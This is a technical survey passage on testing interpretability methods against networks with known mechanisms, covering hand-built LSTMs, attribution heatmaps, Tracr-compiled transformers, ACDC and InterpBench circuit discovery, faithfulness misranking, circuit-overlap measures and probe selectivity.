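Hao fixes the gates f and i at practically 1, so the memory c adds up the values of g, which are tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46 for an a and −0.46 for a b. On `aaabb`, c goes 0.46, 0.92, 1.39, 0.92, 0.46. The network outputs "true" if tanh(c) exceeds a fixed threshold. At the end of this string, tanh(0.46) is 0.43, about twice the threshold, while a count of zero would give 0.

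Two networks solve the subsequence task. One has seven counters. Four count how often each letter has appeared so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a subsequence. After `aaabbc`, the first four hold 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the other three hold 2, 1 and 0 (times a constant). The other network simulates a finite automaton. Each of its hidden units represents one combination of automaton state and latest letter, and the network erases its memory at every step before writing the new combination.

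The bracket network keeps a stack of limited size. With room for four brackets it needs nine units, and after `([(()` they hold the stack `([(` like this:

| Units | What they store | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | items below the top, with 1 for `(`, −1 for `[`, 0 for empty | 1, −1, 0 |
| 4 | top item | 1 |
| 5–8 | height of the stack, as a row of ones | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 9 | whether the stack is empty | 0 |

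When a closing bracket removes the top item, the network has to identify the next one down. It adds units 1, 2 and 3 with weights 1, 2 and 4, so the highest item outweighs everything below it. In the example, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, and the minus sign means the new top item is `[`. The network then multiplies the sum by a large constant and applies tanh, which brings the result very close to 1 or −1.

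### What the attribution methods returned

The five methods calculate a token's score in different ways. Occlusion replaces the token's vector with zeros and measures the change in the output. Saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each entry of the token's vector and adds them up. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by its entry before adding. Integrated gradients does the same with the average derivative along a straight line from an all-zero input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions.

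For the counting task, Hao expected scores of equal size, positive for a and negative for b. For subsequences, only the letters that are part of one should receive a score. For brackets, the last unclosed bracket should receive the highest score.

| Method | Counting | Subsequences (counters) | Subsequences (automaton) | Brackets (stack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | right signs, unequal sizes | mostly right | highlights irrelevant letters | inconsistent |
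| Saliency | all zero | favours late letters | last letter only | all zero |
| Gradient × input | as expected | mostly right | last letter only | all zero |
| Integrated gradients | as expected | mostly right | erratic | all zero |
| LRP | zero for balanced beginnings | misses the first letter of each subsequence | last letter only | finds the right bracket, plus others |

Saliency fails on the counting network because it adds the derivatives for "this is an a" and "this is a b", which are equal and opposite, so every token gets a score of zero. The gradient methods fail on the bracket network because tanh is almost flat at the extreme values Hao's design uses, which makes the derivatives vanish.

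LRP can assign zero relevance to letters whose effects on the memory cancel exactly. On `aabbb`, the memory returns to 0 after the fourth letter. LRP divides the final score between the old memory and the last b, and because the old memory is 0, the first four letters receive no relevance. Hao checked this explanation on 1,000 strings with balanced beginnings by loosening the gates so that the memory would no longer cancel perfectly. With the loosest gates, LRP assigned zero relevance to only 0.2% of those beginnings, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1%. The share was 22% at the first setting with 100% accuracy and 99.8% with the tightest gates.

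Saturation also makes the scores depend on details that hardly affect the network. Hao varied the constant inside tanh in the counter version of the subsequence network. When the constant was 8, gradient times input gave only zeros. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at 64, because it sums gradients along a line that passes through inputs where tanh is steeper. But its heatmaps for 8, 16 and 64 looked different, even though these networks classify every string identically and their counter steps differ in size by less than 0.001.

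### Is the expected heatmap right?

Hao knows the weights but takes the expected scores from the definition of the task, so they are the same for both subsequence networks even though the networks work in quite different ways. The test therefore has ground truth about the mechanism, but what counts as a good heatmap is Hao's own judgement.

That judgement is disputable. In `aacb`, each a forms the subsequence `ab` with the final b, so Hao expects both a's to get nonzero scores. Occlusion gives them zero on the counter network because deleting either one leaves the other to complete the subsequence. Those zeros correctly measure the effect of deleting a single token. LRP's extra highlights on the bracket network are also informative, because the scores of the other open brackets shrink in line with the powers of 2 that the network uses to find the top of its stack.

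An ablation test does not require an expected heatmap. For 100 random strings that contained a target subsequence, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no target subsequence was left. The best possible order removes 42.7% of a string on average, and random deletion removes 96.1%. Integrated gradients removed 47.5% with the counter network but 94.9% with the automaton network. Both networks classify every string the same way, so a user who saw only their outputs could not have predicted which one the method would suit.

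The two networks differ on inputs that aren't strings. An all-zero vector leaves the counters unchanged, so in the counter network it has the same effect as deleting the letter. In the automaton network, it restores the starting state, which erases the effect of everything before it. If occlusion zeroes the c in `aacb`, the automaton network's answer depends only on the b and changes, so the irrelevant c gets a high score. The score accurately reflects the effect of zeroing the c, but for this network that doesn't correspond to any change in the text.

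### Compiling a program into a transformer

Setting weights by hand is slow, and Hao's networks are not transformers. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation transforms the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. `select` compares every pair of positions and produces a table of ones and zeros that acts as an attention pattern. For each row of the table, `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions.

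Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It works in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. List the values that each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these components to layers.
5. Give each variable its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others.
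6. Write out the weight matrices.

A variable with a fixed list of values gets one dimension per value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 elsewhere. A numerical variable gets a single dimension.

Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far, including the current one, are x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
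```

The compiled network first marks each x with a 1, using an MLP. An attention head then has to spread its weight evenly over the current and earlier positions. The compiler gives a selected pair a score of 100 and an unselected pair a score of 0, so after exponentiation the unselected positions have practically no weight. For the input `x a c x`, this gives:

| Position | Token | is_x | Attention to positions 1–4 | frac_prevs |
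|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the head averages 1, 0, 0 and 1. (Tracr also adds a starting token, which receives attention only if a row selects nothing else.) The network has two layers, each with an attention step and an MLP, but the first attention step and the last MLP do nothing. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, with 12 for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

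Even in this small model, a probe can mislead about where the network computes a variable. A probe for "this token is x" would succeed at the input, before the network has computed `is_x`, because the token's vector already contains that information.

Compilers also make it easier to build pairs of networks like Hao's two subsequence networks. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One applies a single joint rule, and the other combines separate checks on the previous and current letters. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions of the 30 possible strings of one to four letters. A method for identifying mechanisms should distinguish the two networks.

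### Circuit discovery on compiled models

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used two Tracr models to test ACDC, their circuit-discovery algorithm. ACDC treats a network as a graph whose edges carry information between components. It starts with all the edges and works from the output back to the input. At each component it removes one incoming edge at a time, replacing what that edge carries with zero or with its value on a different input. If the remaining graph H then reproduces the full model G almost as well as before, the edge stays out. The condition is

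- D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

where D measures the difference between the outputs and τ is a threshold that the user sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

The researchers mostly tested ACDC on language models whose circuits others had already found by hand. They acknowledge that those circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. They know the true circuits for the two Tracr models, which calculate the proportion of x's (10 edges) and reverse a list (15 edges). They compared ACDC with two pruning methods they had adapted: Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep, and HISP, which ranks components using gradients. The scores below summarise how well each method separates the circuit's edges from the rest across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers filled in the gaps between thresholds pessimistically, so a score under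 0.5 is not necessarily worse than guessing.

| Method | Proportion, other input | Proportion, zero | Reversal, other input | Reversal, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced components' values with zeros, but did badly when it used values from another input. Conmy and colleagues write in their main text that ACDC beat both rivals on reversal, but HISP scored higher in their table when the values came from another input. Some components in these models depend only on a token's position, so their values are the same for both inputs and replacing them has no effect. The researchers could find these components only by scrambling the position information in the second input.

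Zero ablation probably works so well on compiled models because their idle parts already output zero. Ablating those parts changes nothing, so ACDC discards them at any threshold above zero. Trained models lack this property. On three tasks in trained language models, replacing activations with zeros instead of with activations from another input lowered ACDC's score, measured against circuits found by hand, from 0.982 to 0.906, from 0.853 to 0.701, and from 0.869 to 0.539. Choosing an ablation method from the Tracr results would therefore have meant picking the worse one for those tasks.

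Conmy and colleagues also built a tiny transformer by hand to expose a weakness in ACDC. Two attention heads each output 1, and an MLP outputs 1 if at least one of them does. ACDC sets the first head's contribution to zero and removes the head because the output doesn't change. The second head is now essential, so ACDC keeps it and returns half of the true circuit. Subnetwork Probing also found only one of the heads, along with some unnecessary parts, and HISP found neither. ACDC's flaw had not shown up on either of the Tracr circuits.

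*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that its method also recovers the same two Tracr circuits perfectly. Several methods now recover these small circuits in full, so the test can't show which of them is best.

### Compressing the residual stream

To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the models' residual streams into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix to translate between the original and smaller streams, and left all other weights unchanged. The training objective rewarded both the correct final output and agreement with the original model after every layer.

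The x-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. When it was compressed to 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the task mostly had their own dimensions, and the vectors for the irrelevant tokens a, b and c disappeared. The position variables overlapped, which is called superposition. `is_x` also shared some of its space with the input dimension for the token x, presumably because the two carry almost the same information.

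A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one, which gives its position in the sorted list. The compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original stores each target position as a 1 in one of several dimensions, but the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

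If a tool described the compressed model's encoding correctly, its output would not match the compiler's labels. The encoding drifted from the compiler's even though training could change only one matrix and penalised differences between layers. Lindner and colleagues see this as a setback for using compressed models as ground truth, but also as a chance to learn how networks tend to represent such quantities.

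### More programs and other compilers

A benchmark needs more than a few programs, and RASP is awkward to write. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs with their compiled weights, using language models to write some of them. Each program had to compile, pass Tracr's validator and match a Python version on 1,000 examples, both before and after compilation. GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest models, produced correct RASP for 57 of 101 test programs (56%) with up to five attempts each, compared with 96% in Python. The researchers wrote the rest by hand and expected the gap to shrink as models improved. Most of the programs have around six RASP operations, but a few have up to 43. The largest network has 2.7 million parameters. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses a set of 121 compiled RASP programs.

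Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because compiled weights are much simpler than trained ones. They argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should have no trouble with compiled ones, so a failure would count against it. Lindner and colleagues, however, point out that a method might rely on properties that only real models have. ACDC's results support this concern, since the setting that worked better on language models was the one that failed on Tracr.

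*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach with a new language and compiler. ALTA can express loops, which it compiles into a transformer that applies the same weights at every layer. It also avoids some of Tracr's very large lookup tables. To check whether a string of N letters from an alphabet of K belongs to a list of V words, a simple lookup table needs an entry for each of the Kᴺ possible strings, whereas ALTA needs only V rules. Its program for SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of variable values but compiles to a transformer with fewer than 2,000 hidden MLP dimensions.

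The ALTA experiments with parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones, show how much a learned solution can differ from a compiled one. One ALTA program works through the string from left to right, combining one more token with the running answer at each layer. For `1 0 1`, the stored values go from 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1 and then 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means even. Another program counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the total is odd. Both programs have perfect accuracy when compiled. But transformers trained on strings of up to 20 tokens behaved like a version of the counting program whose lookup table stops at the largest total seen in training. They handled some longer strings but failed on strings with more ones than appeared in any training string.

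Training favoured the behaviour of the counting program, which has more rules but fewer layers than the left-to-right program. After Shaw and colleagues removed everything that the training data didn't require, the counting program had 31 rules and the left-to-right program had 7, so comparing rule counts would have led to the wrong prediction. A tool could succeed on the compiled left-to-right network without being tested on the kind of solution that training produces. Shaw and colleagues mention test cases for interpretability tools only as a possible use of ALTA.

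In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), AI agents write the weights directly, without a compiler or a special programming language.

### Passing because the network is empty

Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and it has no superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH*. One could find the components that matter in the x-counting model by listing those with nonzero output, without any insight into the algorithm. This method would be useless in a trained network, where almost every component has nonzero output. A Tracr model's variables also lie along single dimensions of the residual stream, so a tool can read them one at a time without searching for directions.

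Researchers can hide the dimensions by rotating the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, but an idle component still outputs zero after the rotation. Compression also leaves all-zero components at zero. Clear structure in these models isn't evidence that training would produce clear structure. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) attributes the readability of Tracr's weights to the compiler and contrasts them with transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, where any readable structure has to come from training.

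Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool. Gupta and colleagues instead train networks to implement Tracr's circuits with more ordinary weights.

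## Networks trained to follow a specified circuit

Gupta and colleagues build on interchange intervention training (IIT), a method described in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021). An interchange intervention swaps activations between two inputs, normally to test a network that has already been trained. IIT uses these interventions to train the network until the swaps have the effect that a chosen program predicts.

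### Training on swapped activations

The method works as follows:

1. Write the program as a graph of variables, and assign some of the network's components to each variable.
2. Pick a variable V and two inputs, a base b and a source s.
3. Run the program on b, but set V to the value it has on s. Call the output P(b, s, V).
4. Run the network on b, but set the components assigned to V to their activations on s. Call the output N(b, s, V).
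5. Adjust the weights to bring the second output closer to the first.

Summed over pairs of inputs, the loss is

- L_IIT = Σ Loss(P(b, s, V), N(b, s, V))

where Loss is an ordinary measure of error, such as squared error. If the sum is zero over all pairs, the program correctly predicts the result of every such swap. The researcher assigns the components before training, so there is no flexible map to fit afterwards, which was the weakness that Sutter and colleagues exposed.

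Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1:

- h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
- the answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero

The network is right on all four inputs. According to the program, h₁ should represent the first input and h₂ the second. If we take h₁ from the input (1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1), both variables are true, so the program returns "true", but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and returns "false". The network gets (1, 1) right only because each unit also responds slightly to the other input.

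The network agrees with the program on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step on the swap above raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly changes the output weights and threshold. The network then agrees with the program on all 32 swaps. The step does not change the network's answers on ordinary inputs, so a normal accuracy test could not distinguish the two versions.

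### Work done outside the circuit

Gupta and colleagues noticed that IIT only ever swaps components assigned to a variable and leaves the others free to do anything. Their example is a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose the network adds up these three outputs:

| Component | In the circuit? | Output |
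|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3x |
| B | no | x + 2 |
| C | no | −x |

The total is always 3x + 2. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping A gives 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, which matches the program's output, so the IIT loss is zero. But B supplies the 2, and swapping B gives 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. A circuit-discovery method that reported that B and C affect the output would be correct, but a benchmark that used the intended circuit as ground truth would count this as an error.

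Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for these components. It swaps a component u that has no assigned variable and compares the output with y_b, the correct answer for the base input:

- L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, N(b, s, u))

In the example, this penalises the difference between 8 and 5. A third loss compares the network's output without any swap to the correct answer.

The strictness loss still lets components outside the circuit contribute constants. If an outside component B always outputs 2, replacing its output on one input with its output on another changes nothing, yet the network needs B to get the right answer. Outside components can also compensate for each other if training swaps only one at a time. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped each outside component with a probability of one half when training the networks they later added to the benchmark, so that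 several changed at once.

### Building and checking InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers, 85 of them trained with SIIT to follow circuits that Tracr compiled from programs. Gupta and colleagues generated 26 of these programs with GPT-4 and took the other 59 from TracrBench. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers proposed for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming the recipient in a sentence about giving.

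Tracr's networks usually have one or two attention heads per layer. The new ones have up to four, which leaves spare heads outside the circuit. Each Tracr head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The researchers trained the 16 networks used in their main evaluation until every swap on the validation data, inside or outside the circuit, gave the right output. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied this training method to 30 more TracrBench candidates in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, but only 8 passed their check.

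On test data, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of the outputs in any of the 16 networks, and at most 1% in 14 of them. In networks trained with plain IIT, some components outside the circuit had large effects. Most components inside the SIIT circuits had large effects, as they should. One component of the circuit for copying the input unchanged had practically no effect, so even a circuit known by construction can contain a component that does almost nothing.

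Replacing components with their mean activations gave similar results, but replacing them with zeros did not. In eight of the 16 networks, zeroing at least one component outside the circuit changed the output. The worst case was a network that computes the share of opening tokens so far minus the share of closing ones. Half of its outside components each changed at least 75% of the outputs when zeroed. In a spam-detection network, zeroing components of the circuit changed no outputs, while zeroing one outside component changed 10% of them.

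Constant contributions probably explain much of this, since Gupta and colleagues found that most of the components outside the circuit with large effects had activations that varied little. They could not explain all of these components, and they concede that the circuits may not be entirely true. Part of the problem is how to define a circuit. The component that always adds 2 belongs in the circuit if the definition covers every component the network needs, but not if it covers only those that respond to the input.

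In another, more worrying check, the researchers replaced all the components outside the circuit with their means at once. The network that computes the fraction of x's no longer gave any answers within 0.05 of the correct one. About 84% were within 0.25, but errors of that size are large when the correct answer is between 0 and 1. The 14 networks that choose among categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. Replacing so many activations can put a network into states it never normally enters, and training had swapped outside components only one at a time. The true circuit can therefore get a poor faithfulness score even in a network trained to follow it.

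The researchers checked how realistic the networks were by comparing them with ones trained in the ordinary way. For the x-fraction task, they compared the distribution of weights in one matrix with that of an ordinary network. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the SIIT network. They also measured accuracy after removing the components that ACDC rejected at a range of thresholds. The SIIT networks' results had a correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr. For most programs, the circuits were also harder for ACDC to recover in SIIT networks than in Tracr ones.

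The networks are still artificial in other ways. Each performs one small task and, as Tan and colleagues point out, lacks the normalisation layers of typical transformers, a limitation inherited from Tracr. Gupta and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoders on them because the networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

### Comparing circuit-discovery methods

Testing edges one at a time, as ACDC does, is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients. If an edge carries the activation z_b on the base input and z_s on the source, its score is approximately

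- (z_s − z_b) · ∂L/∂z

where L is a measure of the network's output and the derivative is taken at the base input. This is accurate only if the output changes roughly in a straight line between the two activations. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) allows for curvature by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

Subnetwork probing also uses gradients. It gives each component a mask that determines whether to keep it, then adjusts the masks to preserve the output while keeping as few components as possible. Another version masks individual edges instead.

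Gupta and colleagues scored the methods on the 16 main networks by edge-level AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This can be read as the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The training fixed what each attention head does as a whole, but not how its internal parts do it, so the researchers counted a whole head as found if a method found any part of it.

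The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a random score from the other method, with ties counted as half. The researchers call values from 0.56 small and those above 0.71 large.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
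| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly did better than EAP. It also clearly did better than component-level subnetwork probing, which earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues had not clearly separated from it. The scoring may explain part of this second result, because a method that selects only components is treated as selecting every edge between them, whether or not the edge belongs to the circuit. Gupta and colleagues also call ACDC substantially better than edge-level subnetwork probing, but the effect is below the threshold for "small" on their own scale, and the p-value is one of ten from pairwise comparisons. They suggest that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but their test on 16 networks only failed to detect a difference (p = 0.099), which doesn't show that the two are equally good.

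EAP may also have done poorly because the networks had very small gradients. The researchers found that the gradients were small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Small gradients would handicap both EAP and subnetwork probing, as they did the simpler gradient methods on Hao's LSTMs. Ordinary networks may not have such small gradients, so the methods might rank differently on them than on InterpBench.

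Two later studies raise the possibility that the strictness loss pushes components outside InterpBench's circuits towards constant contributions, making them easy to spot, like the idle components in Tracr's networks.

- Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used no interventions at all. Their method predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components and keeps only the strongest links. On InterpBench, its circuits were about as close to the true ones as those of EAP and EAP-IG.
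- Tan and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise circuit edges, using 25 pairs of models and tasks with known circuits. On 16 pairs it had not seen, its median AUROC was 0.946. When they removed the connections that let it combine information about neighbouring edges, the median was still 0.926.

Both results could mean that the methods are good, but they would also be likely if a component's own activations largely revealed whether it belonged to the circuit. Tests on ordinary networks would help distinguish between these explanations, although the true circuit in such networks is unknown.

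### A better circuit with a lower score

All these discovery methods rely on a measure of how well a circuit preserves the model's output. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether such a measure can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. They used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks for which other researchers had published circuits in pretrained language models: IOI, completing a range of years with a later year ("Greater-Than"), completing Python documentation ("Docstring"), and writing acronyms.

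They gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness F measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The activations outside the circuit come from other prompts (resampling), or are means or zeros. The behavioural score Q is the share of the full model's answers that the circuit reproduces on 100 different prompts, always under resampling. (For Greater-Than, Q is the share of answers that name a later year.) A pair of circuits is misranked if

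- Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that B is better at reproducing the model's answers while W gets the higher faithfulness score.

To test the score separately from any discovery method, the researchers took each known or published circuit and replaced from one component up to 75% of its components with components from outside the circuit, keeping its size constant. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs, first for pairs of edited circuits and then for pairs containing the original circuit and an edited one.

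| Task | Edited pairs: resampling | Edited pairs: mean | Edited pairs: zero | With original: resampling | With original: mean | With original: zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 | 4.4 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 55.6 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| Ten InterpBench tasks (range) | 0.7–16.3 | 1.1–21.6 | 8.4–70.2 | 0–9.3 | 0–15.6 | 0–77.2 |

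Q always uses resampling, so the high rates under zero ablation partly reflect disagreement between the two interventions. This was to be expected on InterpBench, where the networks had already failed the zero-ablation check. The resampling columns are a fairer test because both scores use the same kind of replacement. In those columns, most misrankings led to only a small loss in Q. Among misranked edited pairs, choosing the circuit with the higher F lowered Q by a median of 1.0 percentage point on the language-model tasks and 0.5 on InterpBench. However, the loss was at least five points for 333 of 2,879 misrankings on the language-model tasks and 1,138 of 4,787 on InterpBench. None of these larger losses involved an original circuit.

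Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level subnetwork probing 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. On the language-model tasks under resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs for subnetwork probing, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG, with average losses between 0.9 and 2.0 points. On InterpBench, it misranked from 2.5% of pairs for EAP-IG to 16.2% for subnetwork probing, with average losses below 0.4 points. When a method returns several circuits of similar quality, faithfulness is evidently a poor guide to which is best, but the choice usually makes little difference to behaviour.

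Their explanation is that replacing the activations outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it. Those components then operate under conditions that may never occur in the full model, and a circuit can score well because it copes with these conditions, an effect the researchers call context distortion. To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs in which the mistake persisted on new prompts and lost at least half a point. Without changing either circuit, they restored normal activations to some of the outside connections, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 cases, a selection corrected the ranking on both the search prompts and new ones. Restoring about 5% of the receiving components' outside inputs was enough in 60 cases.

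A few replaced activations can determine which circuit gets the higher score, even when the replacements come from real prompts. This doesn't show that distortion is the usual cause of misranking. With 50 attempts per pair, the same search might also overturn some correct rankings. The restored activations may supply information that the circuit could not have computed itself, so the researchers offer the procedure as a diagnosis and not as a better score.

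### Behaviour is not mechanism

Q measures only behaviour, although the study's title is about mechanisms. Geng and colleagues defend Q by showing that the original InterpBench circuits reproduce at least 97% of the models' answers, and that Q generally falls as they replace more of a circuit. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the answers without recovering the mechanism, so their results establish failure only as measured by behaviour.

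In their own InterpBench results, the circuits found by EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the known circuit on nine of the ten tasks, and both scored 100% on the tenth. On one task, EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits with an average Q of 100.00%, against 99.93% for the known one. A higher Q therefore doesn't show that a circuit is closer to the known mechanism, since the mechanism itself scored lower than these circuits.

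The 30 circuits may differ less than they seem to. InterpBench listed 30 edges for that task, but the researchers had to include every outgoing connection of the circuit's components to reproduce its behaviour, which brought the total to 587. The discovered circuits also have 587 edges each. They could share the essential edges and differ only in ones that don't matter, but Q doesn't measure whether they do.

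The definition of misranking also misses a case central to validation. If an edited circuit has both a higher F and a higher Q than the known one, the study records no mistake, because it uses Q to judge which circuit is better. On InterpBench, researchers could instead count the edges each candidate shares with the known circuit and check whether faithfulness rises with that number. This would test recovery more directly, though it would treat a genuine alternative circuit as wrong.

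The same data offer some support for the suspicion about small gradients. EAP's circuits reproduced on average only 26% and 59% of the answers on two InterpBench tasks, while on the four language-model tasks they came within nine points of the published circuits. But EAP did about as well as the known circuits on the other eight InterpBench tasks, so if small gradients caused the two low scores, they don't always have that effect.

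### How similar are two circuits?

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from two trained networks and found that measuring overlap with a known circuit brings its own difficulties. Their tasks come from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each input lists some facts and a goal, and the model predicts the next proof step. Four tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Five combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r" from the same facts. Sheng and Fu know which proof rules each task needs but did not specify how a network should apply them, so the ground truth is about the data.

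Researchers compared an ordinary transformer with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit and computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index averaged 0.666, or about eight heads in common. But many heads had equal scores, and the software had broken ties by taking heads in numerical order. With ties broken at random, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common on average, so most of the apparent similarity came from the numbering.

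The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from a random selection that took the connections' scores into account. A high overlap can be just as uninformative. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same network twice, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but at 75% sparsity a random baseline gave 0.75 to 0.77. They recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule, a random baseline, the type of circuit, and the threshold used to extract it.

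Some of their findings were less sensitive to these choices. They ranked models whose reinforcement learning had started from different earlier versions by circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. This is weak agreement, because two circuits can be the same size but share no components.

Interventions provided stronger evidence. Sheng and Fu identified components that belonged to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its individual rules. In the sparse model after reinforcement learning, ablating all of these components lowered accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. They also ablated smaller groups of these components and compared the effects with those of ablating similar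 components from the rest of the circuit. The damage was specific to combined tasks only in some cases.

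## Probes and attribution scores on networks trained on grammars

Like Sheng and Fu, researchers who train a network on strings from a formal grammar have ground truth only about the data. They can label every token with its place in the parse tree, but they don't know whether or how the network finds that place.

Most studies of networks trained on grammars use probes to look for the parse tree. If a probe recovers the tree with 95% accuracy, the activations may encode the tree directly, or they may encode simpler information, such as which tokens are present, from which the probe computes the tree.

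### Control tasks and random networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced selectivity to test whether a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A network trained on English can't have learned these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

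| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes take the first layer of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, as input. Replacing the linear probe with the largest one raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so choosing a probe by its accuracy would have meant choosing the one that gives the weakest evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

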